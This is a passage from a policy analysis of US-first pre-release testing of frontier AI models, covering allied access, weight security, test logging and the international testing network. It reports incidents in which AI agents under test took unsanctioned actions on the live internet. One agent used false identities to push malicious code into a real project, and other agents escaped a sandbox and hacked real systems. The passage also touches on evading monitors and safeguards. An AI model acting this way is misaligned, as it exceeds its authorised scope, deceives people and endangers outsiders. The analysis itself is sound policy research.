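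Both arguments are reasons an ally might distrust a review without a deadline. British officials can't tell whether a delay means the testers need more time or is meant to win a concession on something else. Neither argument is a reason to think that three weeks of American testing makes anyone safer.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the early access in Trump's June order as voluntary and exclusive to the US government. On that reading, the September request mostly made explicit what the order already implied.

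### What an ally loses by waiting

American and British organisations run much of the same software, so a flaw in that software affects both countries. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

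For software like this, it is hard to secure one country first. Its maintainers normally publish a fix for everyone, and attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Systems that have not installed the fix are then in more danger than before. If the US government began fixing its PHP servers without telling Britain, it would have to either keep the fix secret, which is difficult across thousands of servers, or expose its ally. Warning both countries at once would be better.

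The case for the US government testing first is much stronger when a flaw affects only American systems. British testers gain little from learning early about a weakness in software that only the US Navy runs, and Britain loses nothing if the Americans fix it quietly.

An ally can also wait safely if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. That assumption is risky when several companies release models of similar ability within weeks of each other, because an attacker might use a rival's model to find the same flaw during the American review.

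Britain's response to Mythos Preview in April shows what an ally can do with early results. UK AISI published its tests within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and the government wrote to businesses two days after that (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). The security minister, Dan Jarvis, warned them that new models could find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, which used to take rare expertise (Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). If UK AISI had had to wait until three weeks after the announcement to start testing, ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's own claims or send the warning much later.

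Waiting also affects when faults can be fixed. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that UK AISI can still find problems in a later review, but will have missed the period when the developer can change its safeguards before launch. After launch, the developer can fix faults only while customers, and possibly attackers, are using the model.

Finally, the institute that has to wait may be the better equipped one. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. According to Farrell, the British government built that capacity by counting technical experts' pay as research spending, which lets it offer twice the usual civil service salary, and by approving whole classes of jobs at once, which speeds up hiring.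 In October ministers announced another £120 million for the institute.

### Can the American testers do the job?

In the spring of 2026, the American centre, CAISI, looked capable of running a first review. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models from five major* reported in May that CAISI had agreements with five developers and had already run more than 40 evaluations. CAISI can also test in classified settings, which gives it an advantage over UK AISI. If a test needs secret American information about nerve agents or weaknesses in military networks, UK AISI cannot make up for lacking it with money and talent.

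However, forty evaluations is not many for a body that would have to review every major launch. If the centre started after its first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. That would probably not have been enough for September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched six models between the 1st and the 22nd: Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Some of these may be similar enough to share a review, but an evaluation can also be much smaller than a full review of a new model.

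The centre also changed a good deal after May. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*, published in November, the centre had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. One director had lasted only days in April, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute was filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

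Two former officials, who asked the agency not to name them, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI.

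The budget and the lack of a director are good evidence that the centre would struggle with a heavy workload. The reporting arrangement is less certain, because the account of it comes from two unnamed people, and it would not necessarily make the tests worse. These problems matter only to the extent that CAISSI does the reviewing. The September request came from a different office, and the NSA might do some of the testing with staff and methods that outsiders can't assess.

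For an ally, the halt in publication may be more worrying than the budget. If CAISSI tested a model first and shared its results, UK AISI could skip the tests that CAISSI had already run well and spend its time on other questions. Testing in sequence would then be more efficient than having two teams repeat each other's work. The two institutes were still testing together in July, so they may be sharing results privately. But if CAISSI neither publishes its results nor passes them on, UK AISI has to start from the beginning with less time.

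### What three weeks of waiting costs

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on timing. Suppose a developer finishes the final checkpoint of a model 28 days before release. The US government needs 21 days to review it, and UK AISI needs 14 days to test it fully.

If the tests run in sequence, UK AISI starts on day 21 and has 7 days before release:

28 − 21 = 7

If the home government's institute tests first and UK AISI starts its two-week test on day 21, UK AISI is halfway through when customers get the model on day 28, and it finishes a week after release. If both institutes start on day 0, UK AISI finishes on day 14, and the developer has two weeks before release to act on the findings.

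| Arrangement | UK AISI starts | Days of UK testing before release | UK AISI finishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In sequence, 21-day US review | Day 21 | 7 of 14 | 7 days after release |
| In parallel | Day 0 | 14 of 14 | 14 days before release |
| US review starts 7 days earlier than UK test | Day 7 | 14 of 14 | 7 days before release |
| In sequence, 10-day US review | Day 10 | 14 of 14 | 4 days before release |
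| In sequence, developer delays release by 7 days | Day 21 | 14 of 14 | On the new release date |

Governments also need time to fix the flaws that testers find. Narayan said in his October speech that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. At that speed, if UK AISI reports a flaw in government software on day 14, the repair is finished on day 22, six days before the model's release. If UK AISI reports the flaw on day 35, the repair is finished on day 43, after attackers who can use the model have had 15 days to exploit it. Testers often find flaws before the last day, so these are close to the worst cases. Faster repairs make early access more valuable, because when repairs took 50 days, neither arrangement would have protected the system in time.

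Shorter testing also means that testers miss more. Suppose the model has a serious flaw, and that a skilled team would need ten days on average to find it, with the same chance of success every day. UK AISI would miss it about 25% of the time in a 14-day test and about 50% of the time in a 7-day one:

e^(−14/10) ≈ 0.25

e^(−7/10) ≈ 0.50

How much this matters depends on the American team, which has had 21 days with the model in either case. If it is as skilled as the British team, it will miss the flaw only 12% of the time, and the British test is mostly a second check. If the American team would need 60 days on average to find a flaw of this kind, it will miss the flaw about 70% of the time, and the British test matters much more. If the teams' chances of missing the flaw are independent, the chance that both miss it before release is the product of the two.

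| American team | UK AISI has 14 days | UK AISI has 7 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As skilled as UK AISI (10 days on average) | 3% | 6% |
| Much weaker on this kind of flaw (60 days on average) | 17% | 35% |

Halving the British test doubles the chance of missing the flaw in both rows, but that adds 3 percentage points in one and about 18 in the other. A home-first rule therefore adds little risk when the home government has excellent testers and much more when it doesn't. The calculation probably overstates the value of a second team somewhat, because teams that use similar methods tend to miss the same things. But different teams do sometimes find different faults. UK AISI caught GPT-6 Astra attacking the wrong targets after OpenAI's own tests had suggested that the model respected its limits.

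Queues would add to the delay. Suppose that the US government can run two 21-day reviews at once and that six models arrive together. It clears the first two on day 21, the next two on day 42 and the last two on day 63. If the developers release all six on day 28 as scheduled, UK AISI gets four of them only after release. Adding another American team would help more than changing the order of testing in any way.

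### When waiting costs nothing

Testing in sequence costs the ally no testing time if the home review and the allied test both fit between the final checkpoint and release. In the example, the US government would have to finish within 14 days. To leave another eight days for British repairs, it would have to finish within six:

28 − 14 − 8 = 6

With a six-day US review, the United States would still see everything first, and UK AISI could do its full test. But if the US government took all 30 days that the June order provides for before release, and UK AISI had to wait for it to finish, UK AISI would have no time to test the model before release.

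UK AISI's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, so it would fit in the seven days left after a 21-day review. An ally that only runs four-day tests has little reason to object to going second, although tests that short mostly find obvious problems.

The home government could also start testing before the final checkpoint exists. If it spent its 21 days on a version from three weeks earlier, it could finish its main review as the final version arrived, and both institutes could then test that version at the same time. This works only if the model doesn't change much in its last weeks of training. But the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that the earlier one could not, so American testers would have to repeat at least their most important tests.

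A developer can remove the conflict by delaying release, as the last row of the timing table shows. A week's delay gives UK AISI time for its full test, and 15 days would also leave time for the repairs. The burden then falls on the developer and its customers. A company whose rival is about to launch will be reluctant to wait, and neither government can force it to under a voluntary process.

None of this arithmetic applies directly to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic didn't plan a general release that would set a deadline for testing. American organisations could use the model from 1 September, 41 days before Narayan's speech. He did not say whether UK AISI had it too. Delay matters less in one respect, because criminals can't simply buy access to a restricted model. But open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones within four to seven months, so every month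 Britain waits to learn what such a model can do leaves it a month less to prepare for cheaper models with the same ability. An ally can at least use a publicly released model once it is on sale, but a home-first review of a restricted model can go on indefinitely unless somebody sets an end date.

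## How much does access abroad add to the risk of theft or misuse?

One argument for delaying allies' access is that a model is easier to protect when fewer people have it. The added risk depends on what access an ally gets. A thief could steal the weights if the ally holds a copy, or take over a tester's account and use the model. Somebody could record enough of the model's answers to train another model to imitate it. Test findings could leak and show attackers which methods work. A test could also do damage if an agent meant to attack a simulated network attacks a real one.

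| Exposure | Weights held abroad | Queries, safeguards off | Queries, safeguards on | Report of findings only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of a foreign weight copy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stolen tester account | Yes | Yes, and most useful to a thief | Yes, but worth little more than a customer's account | No |
| Distillation from recorded answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Leaked findings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
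| Harm done by test runs | Yes | Yes | Less likely | Not by the ally |

American developers mostly let UK AISI query their models rather than giving it the weights, so the risk of someone stealing a British copy of the weights is largely hypothetical. The risk is still worth estimating, because an ally that wants deeper access may ask for the weights, and because people who object to sharing a model often have this kind of theft in mind.

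### How secure are the weights at home?

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND consulted 31 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and sorted attackers by their resources into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a developer needs against the attacker class with the same number.

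| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of the protections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted in transit |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Few authorised people, a restricted software interface to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
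| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its purpose is to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to.

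Developers are some way below that. Anthropic designs its weight security to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to a security researcher's summary of its August 2026 risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, and it believes that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. This protection is roughly SL3, although RAND's SL3 also covers insiders. Anthropic's safety policy recommends SL4 for the industry (thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

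Outsiders can't easily check how well developers protect their model weights. Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including a rule that two people must approve access, but it redacted its caveats about six of them. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company probably fell short of its earlier standard, which required protection against corporate espionage teams, presumably including any that Google, Microsoft or Amazon could assemble. An Anthropic employee disputed this. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker said that developers' current level of security is "not publicly stated anywhere" and gave her own estimate.

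UK AISI's security is even harder to judge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls the institute "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", but doesn't place it on RAND's scale or any similar one. The institute's ties to the National Cyber Security Centre suggest that it can get good advice, but an American official couldn't tell from them whether it could stop Russian or Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights.

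### What a foreign copy adds

RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate route for stealing weights. If a developer protects its own site to SL4 but sends a copy to an institute at SL2, a thief only has to defeat the institute's SL2 protections.

An example with invented figures shows how copies add up. Suppose the developer's site has a 2% chance each year of losing the weights, and each foreign copy adds an independent chance of 3%. With one foreign copy, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 4.9%:

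1 − (0.98 × 0.97) ≈ 0.049

With five foreign copies, it is about 15.8%:

1 − (0.98 × 0.97^5) ≈ 0.158

Under query access there is no extra copy, so this figure stays at 2%.

The calculation assumes that a theft at one site doesn't change the chance of a theft at another. But sites may run the same server software, and a thief who finds a flaw in it could get into all of them. Thefts would then tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one would be lower than 15.8%. If each site's own chance of theft stayed the same, the chance of at least one theft could be as low as 3%, if the other copies were stolen only in years when a particular foreign copy was also stolen, or as high as 17%, if no two thefts ever happened in the same year.

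A bigger problem is that the 2% and 3% risks aren't fixed. A thief who breaks into an allied institute might find passwords or documents that help them break into the developer's own site, raising the 2%. Attackers also look for the weakest site. If four of the five foreign hosts have a 3% risk and the fifth has a 20% risk, the total rises from 15.8% to about 31%. A developer that shares weights with several allies should therefore worry more about the worst host than about the number of hosts.

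A foreign copy might also be safer than the original. Thiergart and colleagues base their physical security rules on the standards for American rooms that hold classified intelligence, and an allied defence ministry has similar rooms. If such a site had a 0.5% yearly risk, one copy there would raise the total from 2% to only about 2.5%. But government custody does not guarantee security, and RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on it.

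The ally could also delete its copy after testing. If the 3% risk is spread evenly over the year, a copy that exists for 14 days adds only about 0.1 percentage points. Deletion works well against a thief who would need months to break in, but does little against one who is already inside the institute's network and can copy the file the day it arrives.

Developers also make extra copies for commercial reasons, because every data centre that runs a model needs its weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing sites from providers whose security varies. An American official who objects to a British copy should therefore compare its risk with that of the copies that already exist. Whether a new copy is in a commercial data centre or a government laboratory, the added risk depends more on how well the site is protected than on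 which country it is in.

### Stolen accounts and missing safeguards

A developer can't recall stolen weights, but it can close a stolen account once it notices the theft. Until then, the thief can use whatever the tester could, including any version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key that worked with several models, including Mythos Preview. That model was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not obtain any weights. The quick response helped, but the two weeks before it are a better measure of the exposure.

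News organisations reported a similar breach the same month, possibly the same one. According to Fortune (2026), a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. Anthropic told The Next Web that it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. Neither account involves anyone getting in through an allied government.

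The contractors also far outnumbered any institute's testers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, about 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its feedback platforms without the filters against biological weapons. Outside companies vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that many of these companies could not have screened out even someone trying to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

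If UK AISI had 30 testers (an invented number), they would add 0.06% to the group of about 50,000 contractors who had accounts without the biological filters. A spy would value one tester's account more than one contractor's, because a tester may also have a newer model and have the cyber safeguards off. But contractors were easier targets for a spy who wanted any account without the biological filters.

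A stolen account can also help attackers who never use the model to find new software flaws. Anthropic (2026) argued in its September threat intelligence report that the greater danger is that models speed up every stage of an attack and let people with few resources attack more targets. A thief with two weeks of access could plausibly do a lot of damage, even if the model is no better than humans at any single step.

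### Recorded answers and leaked findings

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, takes a lot of answers. In its August risk report, Anthropic counted an attempt as successful only if the attacker collected roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and used them to noticeably improve another model at tasks such as coding, hacking or biology. UK AISI's cyber test in July had 122 runs, about 1% of that. One such test probably produces too few transcripts to copy a model, although each run can be very long.

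The institute's stored records pose a more serious risk than any one test. Anthropic notes that testers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times, so an institute that keeps its transcripts could have more than 10,000 within a few launches. The institute has no obvious reason to train a competing model on them, but a thief might. The stolen archive would contain answers, already sorted by subject, from a model without safeguards. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs, along with its weights, among the assets developers need to protect.

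Anthropic's main defence against distillation would make testing worse. It replaces the model's written reasoning with a summary and uses a smaller model to paraphrase much of what the model writes between tool calls. In Anthropic's experiments, models trained on the altered transcripts improved clearly less at coding and hacking than models trained on the originals, while the results for biology were mixed. But testers rely on the full reasoning to interpret a model's failures, and an institute that receives it would be storing the material most useful for distillation.

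A leaked finding can be just as useful as a leaked archive, even though it is much smaller. The 2024 RAND work concerned weights, which somebody has to copy. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to ideas about how to build models, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation or by letting someone see a screen. A method for getting past a model's filters can often be passed on the same way, and a limit on outgoing data would not stop a tester from remembering it.

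The damage from such a leak depends on how long the method keeps working. CAISI's 2025 method for hijacking ChatGPT Agent lost most of its value after one business day because OpenAI had fixed the flaws. A UK AISI finding would remain dangerous for months if it described a weakness that nobody can fix quickly, or a kind of attack that works on every developer's models. Developers are also careful with such information. Anthropic described some simple ways to disable its internal monitoring only in the unredacted version of its August report, to keep them out of search engines and training data.

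### The 122 runs

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during tests run by UK AISI. The institute was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The difference between the two models is less certain than these percentages suggest, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions behind, and agents in other runs found and used them.

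In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm from any of the actions, but admitted that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert. The agents did not break out of the sandboxes that separate tests from the institute's other systems, and the institute saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. According to Scientific American, the institute's report still called the episode its clearest example yet of an agent persistently, and possibly deceptively, targeting a real person without being specifically told to.

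The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The team found the problem through general monitoring of the institute's systems, because nobody had set up live monitoring of this test.

UK AISI had made other mistakes. In some runs, an error in the instructions made it appear to the agent that the task could be solved only by going beyond what the testers intended. Nobody had told the agents not to act against outsiders. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. These mistakes don't fully explain what happened, since some agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute's technical report, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes,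 leaves open how far the model recognised that the people were real.

### Did it matter that the testers were foreign?

Other organisations had similar accidents that summer, including the developers themselves.

| Test | Where it ran | Internet access | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI's cyber test, July | A British government institute | Deliberately on | 19 unsanctioned actions, with no known harm |
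| Tests of Claude models that Anthropic reported on 30 July | An outside evaluator's systems | Left open by mistake | Models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents |
| OpenAI's cyber test, July | A sealed sandbox | Meant to be blocked | Agents escaped through an unknown flaw and hacked Hugging Face |

Another independent tester reported further incidents on 4 August, the day UK AISI disclosed its case, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The British case did the least harm of those in the table, though this was partly luck.

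Anthropic's cases went wrong for reasons unrelated to the evaluators' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the evaluators wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. The models may then have explained away the evidence that they were attacking real systems. In one case, an invented target had the same name as a real website.

Afterwards, Anthropic imposed the same rules on every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The company had paused all outside cyber tests of unreleased models until the new rules were in place. It evidently saw a problem with how testers set up their experiments, and didn't single out foreign testers.

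A foreign tester can still make an incident harder to investigate or prosecute. In mid-August, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's behaviour in the British test. That might also have happened with a private American tester, but an American court could get records from such a tester much more easily than from a British ministry. American prosecutors would have similar difficulty pursuing a British official who leaked a finding.

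The institute's nationality also affects the risk to weights and findings, because the host government might want them for itself. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use the power of the state against organisations on its own soil. An allied government could in theory order its institute to hand over the weights or a method for getting past safeguards. If the institute had only query access, the government could still get the method but not the weights. A developer already faces this kind of risk from its own government, so the added risk comes from involving a second government whose interests sometimes differ from the first's.

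### What protections cost the tester

When the developer hosts the model, as it mostly does for UK AISI, there is no copy abroad to steal. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to keep their access keys outside the environment where an agent runs, so that a misbehaving agent can't take them. But testers can't examine a model as deeply when they can only query it.

This arrangement may not remain possible if developers adopt much stronger security. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the network that holds the most sensitive models has no outside connections, so a tester in London could not send a prompt to one of those models over the internet. Each group of machines with access to the weights is in a single building. UK AISI would need either permission to send its staff to the developer or an office that met every SL5 requirement, linked to the developer by specially encrypted lines.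 The draft leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance lines against the most capable states.

On-site work would let testers examine a model more closely while the developer keeps the weights and accounts in its own building. Under the SL5 draft, anyone who enters the most secure rooms without an escort needs the highest of five levels of vetting, and nobody may be there alone. Foreign officials would probably have to be escorted and spend time travelling, and they would still leave with knowledge of what they had seen. METR has tried a similarly close inspection. One of its staff spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

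Confidential computing could in principle let an ally hold a copy of the weights on its own premises without being able to read them, because the weights stay encrypted except inside the chip that runs the model. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step for weight security, but in 2024 it wasn't ready for routine use. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. For instance, part of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor.

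The biggest weakness of using commercial hardware to protect a copy of the weights abroad is that it is not designed to withstand someone with physical access to the machine, which an allied government would have. The hardware would therefore protect the weights fairly well against a remote hacker who broke into the institute, but less well against the institute's own government. Testers would also have to get their software approved before running it alongside the weights, which could take up most of a one-week test.

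Logging helps the developer notice a stolen account. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because an attack spread over many requests may look harmless in any single one. It has caught several attacks only by comparing requests over time. The records are useful only if somebody reads enough of them, however. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in a category of traffic of which its monitor read 0.2%. If the monitor picks exchanges at random at that rate, it has about a 10% chance of seeing any of a thief's first 50:

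1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 0.095

Logging a tester's prompts shows the developer what the tester is asking, which is why UK AISI wants developers not to log its prompts. The institute must then monitor its own accounts, and in July its staff took up to three days to notice that something was wrong. The developer could instead record only the time and size of each request. It would notice a sudden jump in use without learning the questions, but might miss a thief who used the account at the same pace as the tester.

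Volume limits slow down anyone trying to steal weights or collect a model's answers. RAND includes a cap on the number of requests per account in security level 3 (SL3) and hardware limits on outgoing data in SL4. Its experts disagreed about the data limits, which some thought extremely useful and nearly harmless and others thought ineffective and a heavy burden on legitimate users.

The first group has a good case when only a few testers use a model. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's weights fill 2 terabytes. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, each using its full budget of 100 million tokens, would come to about 4 gigabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. The weights are 500 times larger. A developer could therefore limit outgoing data to a rate that allows the whole test but makes sending the weights out by the same route very slow. The limit is less useful for a public model,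 because millions of customers together receive far more text than any tester.

A cap on requests is a cruder control, and a low cap would mainly stop testers from measuring rare failures. Testers need about 3,000 attempts to have a good chance of seeing an answer that a model gives once in 1,000 tries, so four such searches would exceed the 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic associates with distillation. Thousands of short answers to the same question would be of little use for training another model, but they would count towards a simple cap just as varied answers would.

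Offline test networks address the harm that agents do during tests. Under Anthropic's new rules, outside evaluators run cyber tests without internet access by default, with an outside connection only to the model. Before each test, they check that the network is closed. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell the model what it may attack. During the test, an automated monitor has to stop any run that goes out of bounds. UK AISI is introducing live monitoring and will require a specific reason before it gives an agent internet access.

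These rules would probably have prevented most of the British incident. They are less certain to stop agents like OpenAI's, which got out of a sandbox that was supposed to be closed. The checks also take time, and Anthropic recommends doing them at length before a test begins. The institute can do much of this work before it receives a new model, but the supervised escape attempt requires the model.

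Testing offline is also less realistic. A real attacker can search the web and download new tools, so an agent without internet access may look less dangerous than it would be in a criminal's hands. Testers can copy common tools into the closed network beforehand, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need. If the agent fails because a tool is missing, testers may wrongly conclude that it lacks the skill.

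## Which other allies get access, and does the international network provide it?

Ten governments belong to an international network of AI testing institutes, but membership doesn't give any of them a right to a withheld model. The network has no legal powers and no models of its own, so each member has to negotiate with developers, as UK AISI does. In 2026 several other allies received one of Anthropic's Mythos models. Most were given access so they could look for flaws in their own software, and few if any were given it to measure how dangerous the model was.

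### From safety to measurement

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy had signed its founding statement and were potential members, but in September the US government named Kenya as the last initial member instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. The other nine were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

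A year later, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that the coordinator will help shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI. The role does not give Britain access to models, and nine months later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI.

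The network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in the summer of 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They had just finished their first good-practice guide for outside organisations that test AI systems. It helps testers who already have access to a model choose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), make results comparable, get the model to perform at its best, and decide what records to keep.

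### Three joint exercises

The network has run three joint exercises, in which members tested the same models and compared their methods.

| Exercise | Models | Who took part | What they measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | United States, Britain and Singapore ran the tests | School maths, reading comprehension, ability in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Singapore, Japan and Britain led | Safeguards in ten languages, and hacking |
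| July 2025 | Six models under code letters, at least three of them open-weight | Nine members, without the United States | Fraud and data leaks by agents in nine languages, and hacking |

None of these models is known to have been unreleased. Anyone could download Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and the two models in the July 2025 hacking tests were also openly released. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the July tests, does not name the closed models. But it cites the developers' statements about which languages each model supports, which suggests that the models were already public products.

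The members chose public models because they were more interested in comparing testers than models, and they found large differences between testers. In the 2024 pilot, three institutes gave Llama the same school maths problems. Llama first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The teams then shared their code and output logs. According to the pilot report by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), they had used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After debugging, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

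The reading test produced a bigger gap, this time because of a deliberate choice. The American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100 and the British team at 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their instructions, so their score is closer to what the model can do. The British had used basic instructions, which gave a score closer to what a casual user would get.

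In the February 2025 exercise, the institutes used a language model to mark answers in ten languages. People who knew the languages checked the marking and found errors, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

Automated marking was still unreliable when the institutes tested agents in July. Two marking models' judgements of whether an agent had behaved safely differed from human reviewers' in about 23% of cases for one model and 28% for the other, and were usually more lenient. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes that such models can't yet reliably replace human reviewers.

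The hacking tests in the same exercise also had faults. Seah and colleagues found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which by itself made four of ten attempts fail. The testers noted that a more capable model would probably have worked around most of these problems, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

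Some members also work in smaller groups. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) jointly tested whether agents expose sensitive data in ordinary use, without an attack.

### Who got Mythos, and what for

A government may get access to a model for testing, which measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, or for defence, which uses the model to find flaws in national software so that engineers can repair them. Defensive use teaches an agency something about the model's hacking ability, but very little about whether it could help someone make biological weapons or how easily a criminal could get past its safeguards.

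In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States known to have tested Mythos Preview. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI said it was in talks with Anthropic, and those talks had given it an idea of how the model worked but no chance to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

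Anthropic widened access for defence in early June by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* repeats a list of countries that the Financial Times got from unnamed sources. The list mostly gives countries and companies, so it does not show which governments could use the model. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* reports that each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Some of those listed may therefore have waited for access or never received it.

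Two governments confirmed that they were included. Japan's finance minister said that her government and several Japanese financial institutions had access and would use it to prepare for threats to the financial industry, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also handles cyber defence, welcomed the Australian government's inclusion, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*.

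The EU took longer. In the spring, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had not yet decided which EU body would use the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By then, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without being offered access.

In late May Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Months of negotiation over the type and scope of access followed, complicated by the American export order of 12 June. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which had come out nine days earlier.

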